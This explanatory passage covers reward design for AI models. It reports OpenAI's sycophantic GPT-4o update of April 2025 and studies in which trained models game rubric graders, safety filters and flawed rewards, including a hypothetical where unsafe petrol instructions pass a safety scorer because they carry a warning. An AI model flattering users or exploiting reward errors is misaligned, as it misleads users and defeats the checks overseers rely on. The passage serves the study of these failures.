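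The second remedy is to let the person change the goal at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue before the person can react. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. To get a better result, the paper assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as much as its measured gains require. This assumption rules out needless losses like those under policy A, but training on helpfulness alone gives no reason to expect it to hold.

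If the robot is efficient, the person should reward the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resource they use. Small enough steps then make the person better off. In the table, the person should reward revenue and engagement quality at the start, but stop or choose other attributes at the midway point.

Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state. At each interval, the person rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest benefit per unit of resource, in proportion to their true value, and the robot holds the rest fixed. All of this requires the person to know how much each attribute matters and to notice when it changes, which is hardest for unmeasured attributes.

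### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

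Before the release, the company ran four kinds of checks:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- A trial with a small number of users recorded ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
- Expert testers talked to the model and judged its behaviour for themselves.

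The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other measurements look good.

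The release decision closely fits the zero-weight case. Sycophancy had no test of its own, so a more sycophantic model could pass every formal check. The testers' doubts were relevant to sycophancy, but they were given too little weight in the decision.

The training fits this case less well. If the primary reward limited sycophancy, then sycophancy already affected the total indirectly, and the new signal diluted that effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the primary reward and 0.7 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 1. The flattering answer has the higher weighted sum once user ratings have more than 40% of the weight. The primary reward loses influence and also competes with a signal that partly rewards sycophancy.

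OpenAI hasn't published the weights, the reward models or the rule that combined them, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The posts also don't show whether a less sycophantic model could have earned equally good user ratings. So we can't tell whether the update gave up frankness needlessly or traded it for approval.

### When the score is wrong

Measuring safety isn't enough if the reward model measures it badly. Suppose the assistant can give response H, the petrol instructions followed by a long safety warning, and the safety model wrongly scores H as safe because of the warning.

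| Response | Scores: helpfulness, safety | True values: helpfulness, safety |
|---|---|---|
| B, spray with precautions | 1, 0.9 | 1, 0.9 |
| H, petrol with a warning | 1, 0.95 | 0.6, 0 |

H dominates B on the scores, but the dominance is reversed on the qualities the scores are supposed to represent. With the original four responses and H available, H maximises the weighted sum whenever helpfulness has more than about 6.7% of the weight. Positive weights still guarantee a policy that is Pareto-optimal on the scores, but the guarantee doesn't extend to those qualities.

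Not every error causes this. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, an error that adds the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors are dangerous when they favour responses that training can make more common.

Researchers have studied this for a single reward model since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score rises as the policy moves away from its starting point and then declines.

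Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a reward with many parts. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A grader model marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each field, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO twice, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then checked the results.

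At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

But qualities that the rubrics mostly left out declined even with the stronger grader. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. In ratings made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

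The rubrics probably explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. Longer answers can meet more of these criteria, so the reward can discourage conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. The trained model was rated more complete, so the original model doesn't dominate it, and a dominance test between the two wouldn't have detected the decline. Asking judges for an overall preference without the rubric did detect it, and nobody had to name the missing qualities first.

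Safety limits have a similar weakness. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, sampled up to 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, discarded those that a safety model rejected, and kept the remaining response with the highest reward. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, the share of chosen responses that a separate classifier judged unsafe was 9.1% with one sample per prompt and 13.4% with 256. With 256 samples and a different reward model, it was 6.8%. The safety model's errors were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the reward model gave high scores to the unsafe responses that passed the safety check.

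Picking the highest-scoring sample involves no training, but it shows how a small error can grow. If 1% of a model's responses are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the best of 100 samples will be unsafe 63% of the time, and the best of 500 will be unsafe 99% of the time.

Lowering the weight on a flawed reward can help, but not reliably. In one experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and added a reward for any negative final answer to imitate a faulty grader. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

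| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% flawed reward | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Flawed reward counts only if the answer is correct | 49.4% | 63.2% |

The 10% weight did not harm the larger model but severely harmed the smaller one. The last rule works because a high score on the flawed reward can no longer offset a wrong answer, but the developer has to know which reward to trust.

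Adding another reward can also reduce the damage. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that image generators trained on one automatically checkable reward began to leave out or simplify backgrounds. Adding a reward for human preferences produced richer scenes and delayed the problem. With long enough training, such shortcuts could still come to dominate the images, so the paper recommends stopping early.
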